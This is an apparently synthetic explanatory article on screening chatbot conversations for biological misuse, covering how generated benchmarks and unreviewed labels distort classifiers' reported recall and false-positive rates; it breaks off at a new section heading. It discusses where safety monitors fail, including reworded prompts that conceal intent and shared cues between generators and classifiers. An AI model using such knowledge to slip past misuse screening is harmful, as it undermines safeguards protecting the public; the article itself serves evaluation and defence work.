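# Synthetic benchmarks for biological misuse screening, and what unreviewed labels do to measured recall

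## How conversations are screened for biological misuse, and how screening is measured

Chatbots built on large language models know enough biology to help working scientists, and some of that knowledge would also help someone make a biological weapon. The companies that run these chatbots therefore screen conversations for misuse. A *misuse classifier* is a model or rule that reads all or part of a conversation and decides whether to flag it as possible biological misuse. To find out how many harmful conversations a classifier catches, a developer needs test conversations already labeled harmful or harmless. Very often a language model writes these conversations, and the label comes from the instruction it was given ("write a harmful example"). Whether anyone with the right training then checks the label varies.

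### What a classifier reads, and what follows a flag

The narrowest classifiers read only the user's prompt, before the chatbot answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes one. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, first used two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reads the prompt and another that scores the answer as it appears and can stop it midway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt, because an answer can look harmless without the question.

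The broadest form of screening examines the whole conversation. Tang (2026), who presents a one-person hackathon prototype in *BioGuard*, argues that a user can collect dangerous knowledge over many turns, none of which looks alarming on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's newest flagship model, describes tests that involve the same difficulty outside biology. Its self-harm and violence tests use conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

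This choice affects measurement because a label has to cover the same text the classifier reads. Cunningham and colleagues attach one label to each whole exchange, so the label doesn't show which sentence made the exchange harmful. A test set of single prompts cannot show whether a classifier detects help that builds up over twenty turns.

An application can respond to a flag by blocking the prompt, sending it to a larger model, asking the user to clarify, logging it or passing it to a person. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a flag on its products blocks the answer and starts an automated review, with human review where needed. It also says that users can lose their accounts for confirmed misuse, and that OpenAI may notify the police in egregious cases. Many systems also run a second check before acting on a flag. In one system that Cunningham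 and colleagues tested, a first classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and sent about a tenth of it to a stronger classifier, which made the decision.

The effect of a false alarm depends on the stage of the screening system at which it occurs. At the first stage it uses some extra computing time, while at the last it denies an answer to a user such as a vaccine researcher. A false-positive rate that is reasonable at the first stage can therefore be far too high at the last, and a published rate means little unless the reader knows which stage it describes.

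### Why "harmful" needs a written policy

Biological knowledge is *dual use*: the same facts and methods serve both legitimate research and weapons. Topic words are therefore a poor guide to harm, and screening by them can both miss harmful conversations and flag harmless ones. A keyword filter that Tang included for comparison caught none of the harmful conversations in his test. *HaloGuard 1.0* emphasizes the second error more, warning that a classifier that treats every mention of a dangerous substance as unsafe will score well on harmful prompts but also block teachers, journalists, lawyers and clinicians.

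A written policy separates the cases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) sets out one with three levels. The top level covers help with weaponisation that has hardly any legitimate use. The middle level, "high risk dual use" biology, covers practical help that could advance a vaccine or therapy but also a weapon. The bottom level covers general scientific explanation that would not equip anyone to do laboratory work.

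The middle level is the difficult one. OpenAI trains its models to withhold detailed practical help of this kind from the general public, but it has also been building a programme to give that help to vetted institutions, with weaponisation still blocked. The same conversation would then break the rules for one user and be allowed for another, and its text would not show which case applied. *True recall*, the share of really harmful conversations that a classifier flags, is therefore always relative to a stated policy. Two developers with different policies could run the same classifier on the same conversations and correctly arrive at different numbers.

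### The basic measures

Tang compared his prototype with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that he used as a filter without further training. The table below uses his results as a worked example. He reports rates rather than counts, so the counts in the first two rows are reconstructed. They assume a test set of 500 conversations and reproduce all of his rates. The third row is hypothetical.

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
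|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on the test set | 277 | 0 | 10 | 213 |
| BioGuard on the test set | 80 | 197 | 0 | 223 |
| GPT-5.4's rates on a million conversations, 100 of them harmful | 100 | 0 | about 44,800 | about 955,100 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags. GPT-5.4 flagged all 277, and BioGuard flagged 80, or 28.9%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags. GPT-5.4 flagged 10 of 223, or 4.5%, and BioGuard flagged none. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. GPT-5.4 flagged 287 conversations, 277 of them harmful, so its precision was 96.5%. *Prevalence* is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here 277 of 500, or 55.4%.

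Both recall figures are *reported recall*, the share of conversations labelled harmful that the classifier flags. Reported recall equals true recall if the labels are right. Tang lists independent annotation by biology professionals as future work, so his figures depend on labels that no outside expert has yet confirmed.

A prevalence above one half is handy for a test and absurd as a picture of real use. Suppose instead that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful (an assumption, chosen for the arithmetic). Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *π* for prevalence. Then

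precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

With *r* = 1, *f* = 0.045 and *π* = 0.0001, this gives a precision of about 0.0022, or 0.2%. In the third row of the table, the classifier still catches every harmful conversation, but it also flags 4.5% of the harmless ones, which are so numerous that reviewers would open nearly 450 of them for each harmful one. The classifier is the same in the first and third rows, but its precision falls from 96.5% to 0.2% because harmful conversations are a much smaller share of the total.

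Only a lower false-positive rate can fix this, because recall in the example is already perfect. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over one month of real traffic. If a classifier combined that rate with perfect recall, its precision would be about 17% at one harmful conversation in 10,000 and 0.2% at one in a million. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful therefore predicts very little about a review team's workload. Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over to real traffic if the harmful and harmless conversations there resemble those in the test.

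Most classifiers produce a score, and the *threshold* is the score above which they flag a conversation. With a lower threshold, a classifier flags more harmful conversations but also more harmless ones. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

Developers choose thresholds to meet a target for either false alarms or recall. Cunningham and colleagues set a false-alarm target, choosing thresholds at which their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. OpenAI set a recall target of at least 95% for the first stage of its two-stage monitor. This stage only separates biology from other subjects. OpenAI measured its recall against synthetic labels, so errors in those labels would shift the threshold that the live system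 uses, as well as distort a published score.

### Why the test conversations are generated

Building a benchmark from real conversations instead is difficult, partly because harmful ones are rare. At the rate used above, one harmful conversation in 10,000, a team would have to search nearly three million conversations to find 277 harmful ones. If the team used an existing classifier to search, the sample would lack the harmful conversations that the classifier misses.

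Real conversations are also private. Companies have obligations to the users whose conversations they hold, and even Sharma and colleagues, working inside Anthropic, took their harmless examples from outside contractors rather than from production data. Independent researchers have even less to work with. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built a public benchmark for screening systems in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, but they had no access to the main AI companies' in-house monitors or to the conversations those monitors screen.

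The last obstacle is that a transcript in which a chatbot gives dangerous help would also help later readers. Tang gives this as a reason for using a *synthetic corpus*, a set of test conversations written by a model, a template or an author rather than collected from users. He also kept the most specific biological transcripts out of his public release. The precaution is sound, but it prevents outsiders from checking the labels of the withheld conversations.

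### How a synthetic corpus comes about, and where its labels go wrong

The pipelines that developers have described in most detail mainly produce training data, but the same steps also produce test sets. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, sets aside 10,451 of its roughly 1.26 million generated records for testing.

Screening starts with written rules. Sharma and colleagues call theirs a constitution, and it lists both permitted and restricted content. Astroware's version has 46 policies, including biological weapons, divided into 2,940 subcategories because a model given a broad instruction tends to return the same few stock examples. Many examples in the harmful subcategories have a harmless counterpart that covers the same topic in similar vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose.

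If a policy is too vague to settle whether a certain kind of laboratory advice counts as harmful, the generator will treat that advice inconsistently across examples, which makes the labels less reliable. Human reviewers face the same ambiguity, but they can discuss it. Mariaccia and colleagues required two reviewers to agree on each harmful or borderline prompt, and had them discuss any disagreements.

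**Generation.** A model then writes text for each category. Ordinary chatbots refuse to write harmful examples, so Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to be helpful without the usual training to avoid harm. It still produced some refusals, which they filtered out with a second model. Such filters can miss refusals. When the HaloGuard pipeline translated harmful prompts into other languages, it produced a refusal in Swahili that an English keyword check could not recognise. Without a better check, that refusal would have entered the corpus as an example of a harmful request.

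Softened text is harder to catch than an outright refusal because it contains no apology for a filter to find. A generator may produce text that sounds menacing but is too vague or too wrong to help anybody, and only a reader who knows the biology would notice that the dangerous part is missing.

A *constructed label* comes from the instruction given to the generator, so it records what was requested, even if the generator wrote something else. The text can drift to a neighbouring subject, or a "harmless" example meant to sit close to the line can contain real practical help. *HaloGuard 1.0* treats both errors as routine. An automated gate rejects or rewrites "harmless" examples that contain such help. A model acting as judge compares records with the policy and rewrites those that have drifted, but it skips batches that contain encoded text, which it cannot read.

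These checks surely remove many errors, but they do not turn a constructed label into a *reviewed label*, which a qualified person has given or confirmed without having produced the conversation or seen the classifier's verdict. A model that judges another model's output may make the same mistakes, and a human reviewer needs expertise in the kind of harm being judged. The two reviewers in the benchmark by Mariaccia and colleagues were experts in AI safety, which is reasonable for a benchmark of eleven kinds of harm but thin expertise for judging virology. Similarly, OpenAI has said that most of the specialists it hires to attack its safeguards lack expertise in biological risk and may be unable to judge whether an output is harmful.

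**Split and scoring.** Finally, the developer divides the corpus into training and test portions, runs the classifier on the test portion and scores the results. A careless split distorts the score without changing any labels. If a harmful prompt is in the training portion and its harmless twin is in the test portion, the score partly measures whether the classifier recognises the topic. Astroware therefore keeps each prompt, its twin and all their variants and translations in the same portion.

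Scoring assumes that every label is correct. If a refusal in the corpus is wrongly labeled harmful, a classifier that rightly lets it pass is charged with a miss, while one that flags it because of a few alarming words is credited with a hit. Wrong labels can therefore make a good classifier look worse and a crude one look better, and the score alone does not show which has happened.

### Right labels and realistic conversations

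Even if biologists had confirmed every label in a synthetic corpus, the recall measured on it could mislead, because the conversations might not resemble what real users type. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, generated prompts tend to be too grammatical, too uniform in style and too explicit about what the user wants. A classifier can do well on such prompts and still miss a fragmentary, misspelled request from a user who never states a purpose. Astroware has the generator imitate the tone and length of real prompts, which may narrow the gap, but only a comparison with real conversations could show by how much.

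Whether the labels are right is a separate question from whether the conversations resemble real ones. OpenAI's 2025 tests of its monitor show the difference. The first-stage test used prompts and answers that represent production traffic, but their labels were synthetic and unreviewed. For the second stage, biology experts labelled every example by hand, but the examples did not resemble average traffic because OpenAI had picked them for difficulty and included cases that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

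## Benchmarks built from generated conversations

BioGuard, the source of the worked example above, is a useful case because Tang published the code, the settings and a sanitised set of test conversations along with the results. Tang built it at a three-day hackathon in April 2026. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected more than 100 teams to produce research prototypes there. BioGuard should be judged as a prototype, but its test has the same weaknesses as the tests in larger projects, and they are easier to see in a small one.

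### What BioGuard's test measured

BioGuard scores an exchange on three scales: how relevant it is to misuse, how much procedural detail or practical know-how it contains, and how much it adds to what the user can do. It combines these scores over the whole conversation and issues a decision with a record of the reasons, which a reviewer can check. In the test, it caught 28.9% of the harmful conversations and flagged no harmless ones, while GPT-5.4 caught all the harmful conversations and flagged 4.5% of the harmless ones.

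The counts in the earlier table are inferred from Tang's unrounded rates, which have four decimals and so fit few possible counts. Up to 277, only 187, 232 or 277 harmful conversations can produce a recall of 0.2888. Of these, only 277 allows a whole number of false alarms, ten, that matches GPT-5.4's precision of 0.9652. Ten false alarms at a rate of 0.0448 imply 223 harmless conversations. The smallest test set that fits therefore has 500 conversations, and the round total makes the inference more believable. It remains uncertain because a set with twice as many of each kind would produce the same rates.

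### Sampling error in small test sets

A synthetic test set is a sample of what its generator could have written, and another sample would give somewhat different rates. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, print the standard formula for an exact 95% interval. If a classifier flags *k* of *n* harmful conversations, the interval for its recall runs

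from *B*⁻¹(0.025; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1) to *B*⁻¹(0.975; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*),

where *B*⁻¹ is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative function. The lower end is the recall at which *k* or more hits would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the recall at which *k* or fewer would. For BioGuard's 80 hits in 277, the interval is about 24% to 35%.

An observed rate of zero needs only an upper bound. If the true false-positive rate were *u*, all *n* harmless conversations would pass with probability (1 − *u*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% gives

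*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n*. For 223 harmless conversations the bound is about 1.3%. BioGuard's perfect score is thus compatible with roughly 13,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. To support a rate as low as the 0.05% that Anthropic reports from real traffic, a test would need about 6,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

The gap between BioGuard and GPT-5.4 is much too large to be sampling error. GPT-5.4 caught all 277 positives, which puts its recall on this kind of text at 98.9% or more. Its false-positive rate is less certain, with an interval from about 2% to 8%. These intervals don't account for label errors, which could move all the figures further.

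Meng and Zhang's own test of a runtime filter is much smaller, with 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts. They tried three keyword lists. Their rates correspond to these counts:

| Keyword list | Harmful prompts caught (of 30) | Safe prompts flagged (of 30) | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 13 | 1 | 25% to 63% |
| Human-curated | 18 | 2 | 41% to 77% |
| Combined | 22 | 13 | 54% to 88% |

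The intervals are too wide to quote any of these recall figures to the nearest percent. The combined list can't have lower recall than the other lists, because it contains them and catches every prompt they catch. The informative result is that going from the curated list to the combined one caught four more harmful prompts but also flagged eleven more safe ones.

All these intervals assume that each test item is an independent draw. Generated text often breaks this assumption, because a generator can turn one template into many near-copies. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its system screens structured genome-editing plans rather than conversations, but the same statistics apply. The system refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on the rate of wrong refusals. But the plans came from only three templates. If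 the templates are the independent units, the same formula with *n* = 3 gives an upper bound of 63.2%.

Ali and colleagues report both bounds, which most authors do not. The right value lies between them and depends on how much the plans from one template differ. Tang does not say how many distinct patterns his 223 harmless conversations were generated from, so 1.3% is the most favourable bound his data allow.

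### How to read the comparison

Tang names recall at a false-positive rate of 5% as his main measure, but his results compare the systems at different rates. GPT-5.4 had a false-positive rate of 4.5%, and BioGuard had a rate of zero. A 5% limit would have let BioGuard flag up to 11 of the 223 harmless conversations. A lower threshold might well raise its recall above 28.9%, but the published figures do not show by how much.

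GPT-5.4 wins on the announced measure because it catches every harmful conversation and keeps false alarms under the 5% limit. Tang argues that its false alarms could still seriously disrupt legitimate research. He is probably right, since harmful conversations are rare in real traffic. If so, the 5% limit was set too high.

The ablations, which are reruns with part of the system removed, are less favorable to BioGuard. Tang found that variants reading only the context available before the chatbot answers, or only the context after it, sometimes had higher recall on this corpus than the full system. The argument for BioGuard is that reading a whole conversation reveals misuse that is hidden in its separate parts, so the full system should have had the higher recall. Tang attributes the result to the rule that combines the scores, which he says needs calibration. That is plausible, since a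 rule that averaged over many innocent turns, for example, would dilute one alarming turn. But until someone fixes the rule and reruns the test, the recall figures don't support the main claim.

GPT-5.4's perfect recall also raises a doubt about the corpus. Tang groups GPT-5.4 with the methods that judge one prompt at a time. If it worked that way here, each of the 277 harmful conversations contained a prompt that looked harmful by itself, and the corpus has none of the gradual cases that BioGuard was built to catch.

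Tang's keyword filter flagged nothing, harmful or harmless, so none of the test conversations, all presumably about biology, contained anything on its list. (Its precision appears as 0 but is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.) The list may have been very short, or the harmful conversations may avoid alarming words, either to make the test harder or to make the text safer to publish. Tang does call the corpus difficult, and he sanitised what he released. In either case, the result reflects how one list fits one way of writing and is little evidence about keyword filters in general. Meng and Zhang's lists caught between 43% and 73% of their harmful prompts.

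It is also odd that GPT-5.4 identified all 277 harmful conversations even though none contains a listed keyword. One explanation is that the generator wrote harmful conversations in a recognisable style. A biologist could probably settle this in an afternoon by reading a few dozen of the published ones.

### How other corpora depend on their construction

*Benji-Bio* (Ayasi, 2026), a project from the same hackathon, shows how much a keyword monitor's score can depend on wording. A language model wrote its 40 prompts about biosecurity policy, each labelled allow, caution, escalate or refuse. The simplest keyword monitor correctly labelled 65.4% of the original prompts but only 21.4% of the reworded ones. These percentages match 17 of 26 and 3 of 14, so the confidence interval for the second runs from about 5% to 51%.

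A monitor with a broader keyword list got all 14 reworded prompts right. Ayasi explains that most of them were explicit about evasion or deliberately ambiguous. The benchmark also held no prompts back from the person who wrote the keyword lists, so the perfect score may show only that the list suits these prompts.

Ayasi's "under-refusal rate" measures how often a monitor treats risky prompts as safe. The published values fit only if the rate is a share of all 40 prompts, including the safe ones. The simplest monitor's rate of 40% therefore means that it missed 16 risky prompts and that its recall is below the 60% a reader might infer.

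*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite problem, harmless prompts that contain alarming words. It studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a chatbot's internal activations. One Claude model wrote a prompt for each combination of about 64 biological keywords and 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues and translations, which produced roughly 768 prompts. A second Claude model rated how suspicious each prompt looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the final set contains only the 448 that scored 1.

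This filter probably removed most wrongly labelled prompts. It will also have removed many harmless prompts that look slightly suspicious, which are the most likely to cause false alarms in use. Even on the easy prompts that remained, every probe did worse than in the main biology tests, and a fine-tuned classifier showed a similar drop.

The same work shows how much a score depends on the harmless conversations in the test. He and colleagues use a measure that summarises recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on which random guessing would score about 2%. Their probe scored 96.0% on a test that combines harmful conversations from Cunningham and colleagues with harmless ones from WildChat. On an in-house set called Bio-Conv, in which both kinds are about biology, it scored 68.3%. An earlier type of probe fell from 93.4% to 19.6%. The harmful conversations also differ between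 the two sets, so the harmless ones may not explain the whole drop. But a classifier can do well on the first set by recognising the subject, which would not work on Bio-Conv.

A template can make a test easy in a similar way. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPIKE-Bench, which is built from 631 entries on toxin proteins in a public database. A language model expanded each entry into a request to design such a protein. The labels have a firmer basis than most constructed labels because human curators had reviewed the database entries. Pharmacologists also study venom toxins, however, so whether every such request is misuse is still a question of policy.

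Quan and colleagues trained a classifier called BioSafe-Guard on 300 toxin prompts and 300 harmless protein prompts, none of them in the benchmark. It caught 98.9% of the benchmark prompts, missing seven. When they reworded requests to conceal the intent, the figure fell to 92.0%.

They also trained an ordinary language model, without BioSafe-Guard's biomedical pretraining, on the same 600 prompts. It caught 97.5% of the benchmark and blocked only 0.7% of the harmless generated test prompts. But when they placed it in front of a chatbot answering questions from a public biology exam, the chatbot's score fell from 94.0% to 55.5%. Despite its low false-positive rate on the generated prompts, the filter must have blocked about four in ten of the questions the chatbot would otherwise have got right. BioSafe-Guard performed almost identically on the synthetic test but lowered the exam score by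 less than one point.

SPIKE-Bench consists of single prompts, but Quan and colleagues also tested requests spread over several turns. BioSafe-Guard had flagged 97.8% of them by the third turn. This figure includes requests flagged at any earlier turn, so it can only rise as turns are added. False alarms accumulate in the same way. BioSafe-Guard blocks 1.0% of harmless prompts, and at that rate a harmless conversation would have about a 3% chance of being flagged within three turns, if the turns were independent. The developers warn in the classifier's model card, *BioSafe-Guard*, that requests spread over several turns are outside the kind of text they trained it on.

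*BioShield* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents BioRisk-5, a dataset that labels each question by its category alone. Diagnostic questions get a harm score of 1 or 2, questions about growing organisms get 3, questions about spreading them get 4, and questions about genetic modification get 5. A student's routine question about modifying an organism would therefore be rated more harmful than any question about spreading a disease. *BioShield* describes the fourth category as having no safe use, yet its printed example is about choosing an animal model, which vaccine researchers also have to do. Even if a reviewer applied this scheme perfectly, the labels would be a poor measure of harm.

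Das and colleagues also report that an early version of their system cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 22.7%, but they give neither the starting rate nor the number of attacks. The figure could reflect 5 successes in 22 attacks, with an interval from 8% to 45%, or 227 in 1,000, with an interval about five points wide.

| Corpus | Size | Author of the text | Author of the labels | Review | Stated limits |
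|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioGuard (Tang) | 500 conversations (inferred) | Synthetic, method not described | Not described | Planned | No real attack traffic, scoring rule needs calibration |
| Benji-Bio (Ayasi) | 40 prompts | A language model | Not named | None by biosecurity experts | Too small for firm statistics, no operational biology |
| Biosecurity Agent (Meng and Zhang) | 60 prompts | Not named in the methods | Not named in the methods | None described in the methods | Text-only models |
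| BioRisk-5 (Das and colleagues) | Not given | The researchers, with some questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge | The researchers, by category | None reported | Early prototype |
| BioFirewall (Ali and colleagues) | 288 legitimate plans, plus 844 protein sequences in a held-out test | Three templates for the plans, public data for the sequences | Outside databases where possible | Comparison with independent resources | Harmless stand-ins for real agents, step from request to plan untested |
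| SPIKE-Bench (Quan and colleagues) | 631 prompts, with a multi-turn test on a subset | A language model, mainly from one template | Follows from the database entry | Curators reviewed the entries | One English template, multi-turn coverage incomplete |
| Keyword set (He and colleagues) | 448 harmless prompts | One Claude model | A second Claude model | By that model only | Probes weaken in long technical conversations, adaptive attackers not tested |

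No row lists a qualified reviewer who checked each text against a written policy, although some benchmarks have had that kind of review. The labels also describe different things. An Ayasi label specifies a response, a BioRisk-5 label ranks a category, and a SPIKE-Bench label identifies a requested protein as a toxin. Recall figures from different rows therefore can't be used in a single ranking of classifiers.

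### Why researchers choose generated text

Repeatability is one reason to test on generated conversations. Tang fixed the random seed and recorded the data splits and settings in a versioned file, so that others could rerun the test and compare platforms. Real traffic doesn't allow this because it changes from month to month. But a fixed corpus gives repeatable results only if the classifier is fixed too. Ali and colleagues, who tested commercial language models as judges, found that the models behind the same service had changed between two runs. They also note that identical queries do not always get identical verdicts, even at a fixed sampling temperature. Both problems could affect Tang's GPT-5.4 results.

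Generated conversations can also be made safe to publish. Ayasi left out protocols, sequences and laboratory instructions, so the whole benchmark is safe to release. However, the prompts labelled "refuse" therefore contain no dangerous biology, and a monitor can do well on them by recognising talk about evading rules, even if it cannot recognise dangerous technical help. Ayasi acknowledges that the choice limits coverage of real work. Quan and colleagues kept realistic prompts and released them only to researchers whose requests they review individually. That seems better for the harmful part of a corpus, because it lets outsiders check the labels without making the text public.

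Generation can also supply cases that real traffic would rarely contain, including ones that no user has yet tried. For training data on chemical weapons, He and colleagues had a model extract separate rules from a written policy, then combined each rule with expert and amateur personas and with different situations. A model wrote a harmful and a harmless variant for every combination. This method gives a rare combination as much weight as a common one. If a test set has the same structure, its overall recall is an average over the combinations its designer chose, so adding personas or situations can change the figure even if the classifier stays the same. Recall for each category is more informative, but it divides an already small sample. Splitting BioGuard's 277 harmful conversations evenly over ten categories would leave about 28 in each, fewer than Meng and Zhang had in their whole harmful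 set.

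## How wrong labels change reported recall

A larger test set narrows the confidence intervals described above but doesn't correct the error caused by wrong labels. If one label in ten is wrong, recall measured on a million conversations will be precise but still inaccurate.

### The formula for reported recall

Consider only the conversations labelled harmful. A share *p* of them, the label purity, really are harmful, and the classifier flags a share *r* of those. The remaining 1 − *p* are harmless conversations with the wrong label, and the classifier flags a share *q* of them. The scoring counts every flag as a hit, so the reported recall is

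*R* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

As long as no harmful conversations sit among those labelled harmless, *r* is the true recall.

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 conversations labelled harmful, but only 900 of them are actually harmful. A classifier with a true recall of 95% flags 855 of those 900. Its reported recall is 85.7% if it also flags 2 of the 100 mislabelled conversations, and 95.5% if it flags all 100. The same number of wrong labels can therefore produce scores nearly ten points apart.

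Subtracting *r* from both sides gives the direction of the error:

*R* − *r* = (1 − *p*)(*q* − *r*).

Reported recall is too low if the classifier flags harmless conversations mislabelled as harmful less often than truly harmful ones, and too high if it flags them more often. The error cannot exceed the share of harmful labels that are wrong. Wrong labels can more easily inflate the reported recall of a weak classifier than a strong one. If true recall is 30%, reported recall is too high once the classifier flags more than 30% of the mislabelled conversations, while a classifier with a true recall of 95% would have to flag more than 95% of them.

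### Independent errors lower the score

Label errors are independent of the classifier's errors if the classifier is equally likely to misjudge mislabelled and correctly labelled conversations of the same true class. The classifier then flags mislabelled harmless conversations at the same rate as other harmless ones, so *q* equals its false-positive rate *f*. Any useful classifier flags harmful conversations more often than harmless ones, so *q* is below *r* and the reported recall is too low.

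Gart and Buck worked out this case in 1966 for medical screening, where researchers often have to compare a new test with an established one that also makes mistakes. Anyone who ignores the established test's false positives will overestimate how often the new test misses the disease, as Hui and Walter summarise the result in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980). Medical Algorithms' reference page *Formulae of Buck and Gart for Apparent Sensitivity and Specificity* writes the result in terms of the disease's prevalence and both tests' error rates. Regrouping the terms gives the formula above with *q* = *f*.

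McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) measured this effect in a simulation in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*. They gave 100 sick and 100 healthy patients a test that caught 97% of the sick and wrongly flagged 15% of the healthy. When they flipped a random 5% of the reference diagnoses, the measured recall fell to 92.9%. The formula gives the same figure: 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.929.

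If a share *p* of the conversations labelled harmful really are harmful, a perfect classifier flags only those, so its reported recall is exactly *p*. McHugh and colleagues conclude that a requirement of 99% recall can be nearly unachievable even for a perfect test. A classifier whose reported recall *R* is above *p* must be flagging some of the mislabelled harmless conversations, at least a share (*R* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of them. BioSafe-Guard, for example, caught 98.9% of the toxin requests in SPIKE-Bench. If a policy allowed a tenth of all the toxin requests as legitimate venom research, BioSafe-Guard must have flagged at least 89% of the allowed ones.

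GPT-5.4 is the extreme case, with a reported recall of 100% on Tang's test. It flagged every conversation labelled harmful, including any that were mislabelled. If a fifth of those labels were wrong (an assumption, since nobody has published a check), GPT-5.4 flagged about 55 harmless conversations that were counted as correct detections. Its real false-positive rate would then be about 23% (65 of 278), instead of the reported 4.5%. So either nearly all the labels are right, or GPT-5.4 makes the same mistakes as the process that produced the labels.

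### How a classifier and its labels come to share errors

It is reasonable to assume that label errors are independent of classifier errors when documents are mislabeled at random, but this is a poor assumption for constructed labels, because each text is generated to look like its label. A softened conversation that is labeled harmful but lacks practical help will usually keep the outward signs of harm, such as a pathogen's name and a secretive user, so a classifier that reacts to those signs is credited with a true positive.

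Suppose a classifier flags a conversation only when it contains a pathogen's name, and always does so. If the generator includes a name in 95% of the texts it writes to the "harmful" instruction, whether or not the text is actually harmful, then *r* and *q* are both 0.95, and so is *R*, whatever the value of *p*. *R* would be the same even if half the labels were wrong. The fault would appear only on other text, where the classifier would flag clinicians who name a pathogen and miss harmful requests that don't name one.

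Some failed generations lower measured recall. A refusal mislabeled as harmful contains few alarming signs, so a classifier will flag it about as rarely as other harmless text. Suppose that 5% of the "harmful" conversations are refusals, flagged 2% of the time, and another 5% are menacing but useless texts, flagged 95% of the time. A classifier with a true recall of 95% would then report about 90%. In practice *q*, the flag rate for failed generations, is an average over several kinds of failure, and a developer who doesn't know the mix can't tell how far the score is off.

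Models from the same family can make the same errors even when no single obvious cue causes them. Models from one developer are probably trained on overlapping data and similar feedback, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes about what is dangerous. If one model writes a corpus, a second checks it and a third is fine-tuned as the classifier, a mistake can go uncaught at every stage. The keyword set of He and colleagues is open to this risk because one Claude model wrote it and another rated it.

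Label errors and classifier errors can also coincide because some items are hard. Conversations near a policy's boundary are the most likely to be mislabelled, and harmless conversations near it are the most likely to trigger a classifier. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports a similar pattern in document search, with a strong and consistent correlation between how highly search systems rank a document and how likely two people are to disagree about its relevance, although the strength varies a good deal by topic. Those people and systems had not been trained together, so *q* will probably be somewhat higher than the ordinary false-positive rate even with independent biologists as labellers.

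In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured the effect of one shared cue on labels for toxic comments, rather than biological misuse. They compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. All seven language models they tested, which came from several developers, over-flagged comments containing the word. Choosing a generator and a classifier from different model families therefore does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

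This bias did not appear when Haiku labelled chatbot dialogues, so it may not affect misuse screening. Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person and had the models relabel the comments, which removed two thirds of a false trend in Haiku's labels. A developer could apply the same method to misuse screening by replacing the pathogen names in a corpus with neutral words and counting how many verdicts change.

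In simulations of diagnostic tests, Phelps and Hutson (1995), in *Estimating diagnostic test accuracy using a "fuzzy gold standard"*, found that estimated accuracy fell when the errors of the test and the reference were independent, but could be overstated when they were dependent. McHugh and colleagues call such overstatement rare and leave it out of their simulations because it is usually impossible to measure. Treating it as rare may be fair when a laboratory test is compared with a doctor's diagnosis, but is much less reassuring when language models supply both the labels and the verdicts.

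### Bounds when nobody knows *q*

Even without any information about *q*, a developer can say something about true recall, because *q* must lie between 0 and 1. Solving the formula for *r* at these two extremes gives

(*R* − (1 − *p*))/*p* ≤ *r* ≤ *R*/*p*.

If the lower bound is negative, 0 takes its place, and if the upper bound is above 1, 1 takes its place.

BioGuard flagged 80 of the 277 conversations labelled harmful, so its reported recall is 0.2888. If *p* were 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, about 55 of the 277 would be harmless and 222 harmful. True recall would then lie between 0.11 (25 of 222), if all 55 mislabelled conversations were among the 80 flagged, and 0.36 (80 of 222), if none were.

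The range of possible true recall depends heavily on the assumed purity, *p*. It is 21% to 32% if *p* is 0.9, and 0% to 41% if *p* is 0.7. Sampling error widens the range further. If *p* stays at 0.8 and we use BioGuard's 95% interval of 24% to 35% instead of the single figure, the range is roughly 5% to 43%.

These are worst cases, and BioGuard's other results suggest that its true recall is towards the upper end of the range. It flagged none of the 223 conversations labelled harmless. For its true recall to be near 11%, it would have to flag every harmless conversation mislabelled as harmful while passing every correctly labelled harmless one, which would require a very strong shared cue. If its errors were independent of the labels, wrong labels would make the published 28.9% an underestimate of its true recall.

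The bounds are also useful for comparing models. GPT-5.4's reported recall is 100%, so both of its bounds are 1 at any purity *p*. BioGuard's upper bound reaches 1 only if *p* drops to 0.29, so GPT-5.4 would still have higher recall even if half of the "harmful" labels were wrong. GPT-5.4's reported false-positive rate is much less certain, as calculated above.

### Harmful conversations labelled harmless

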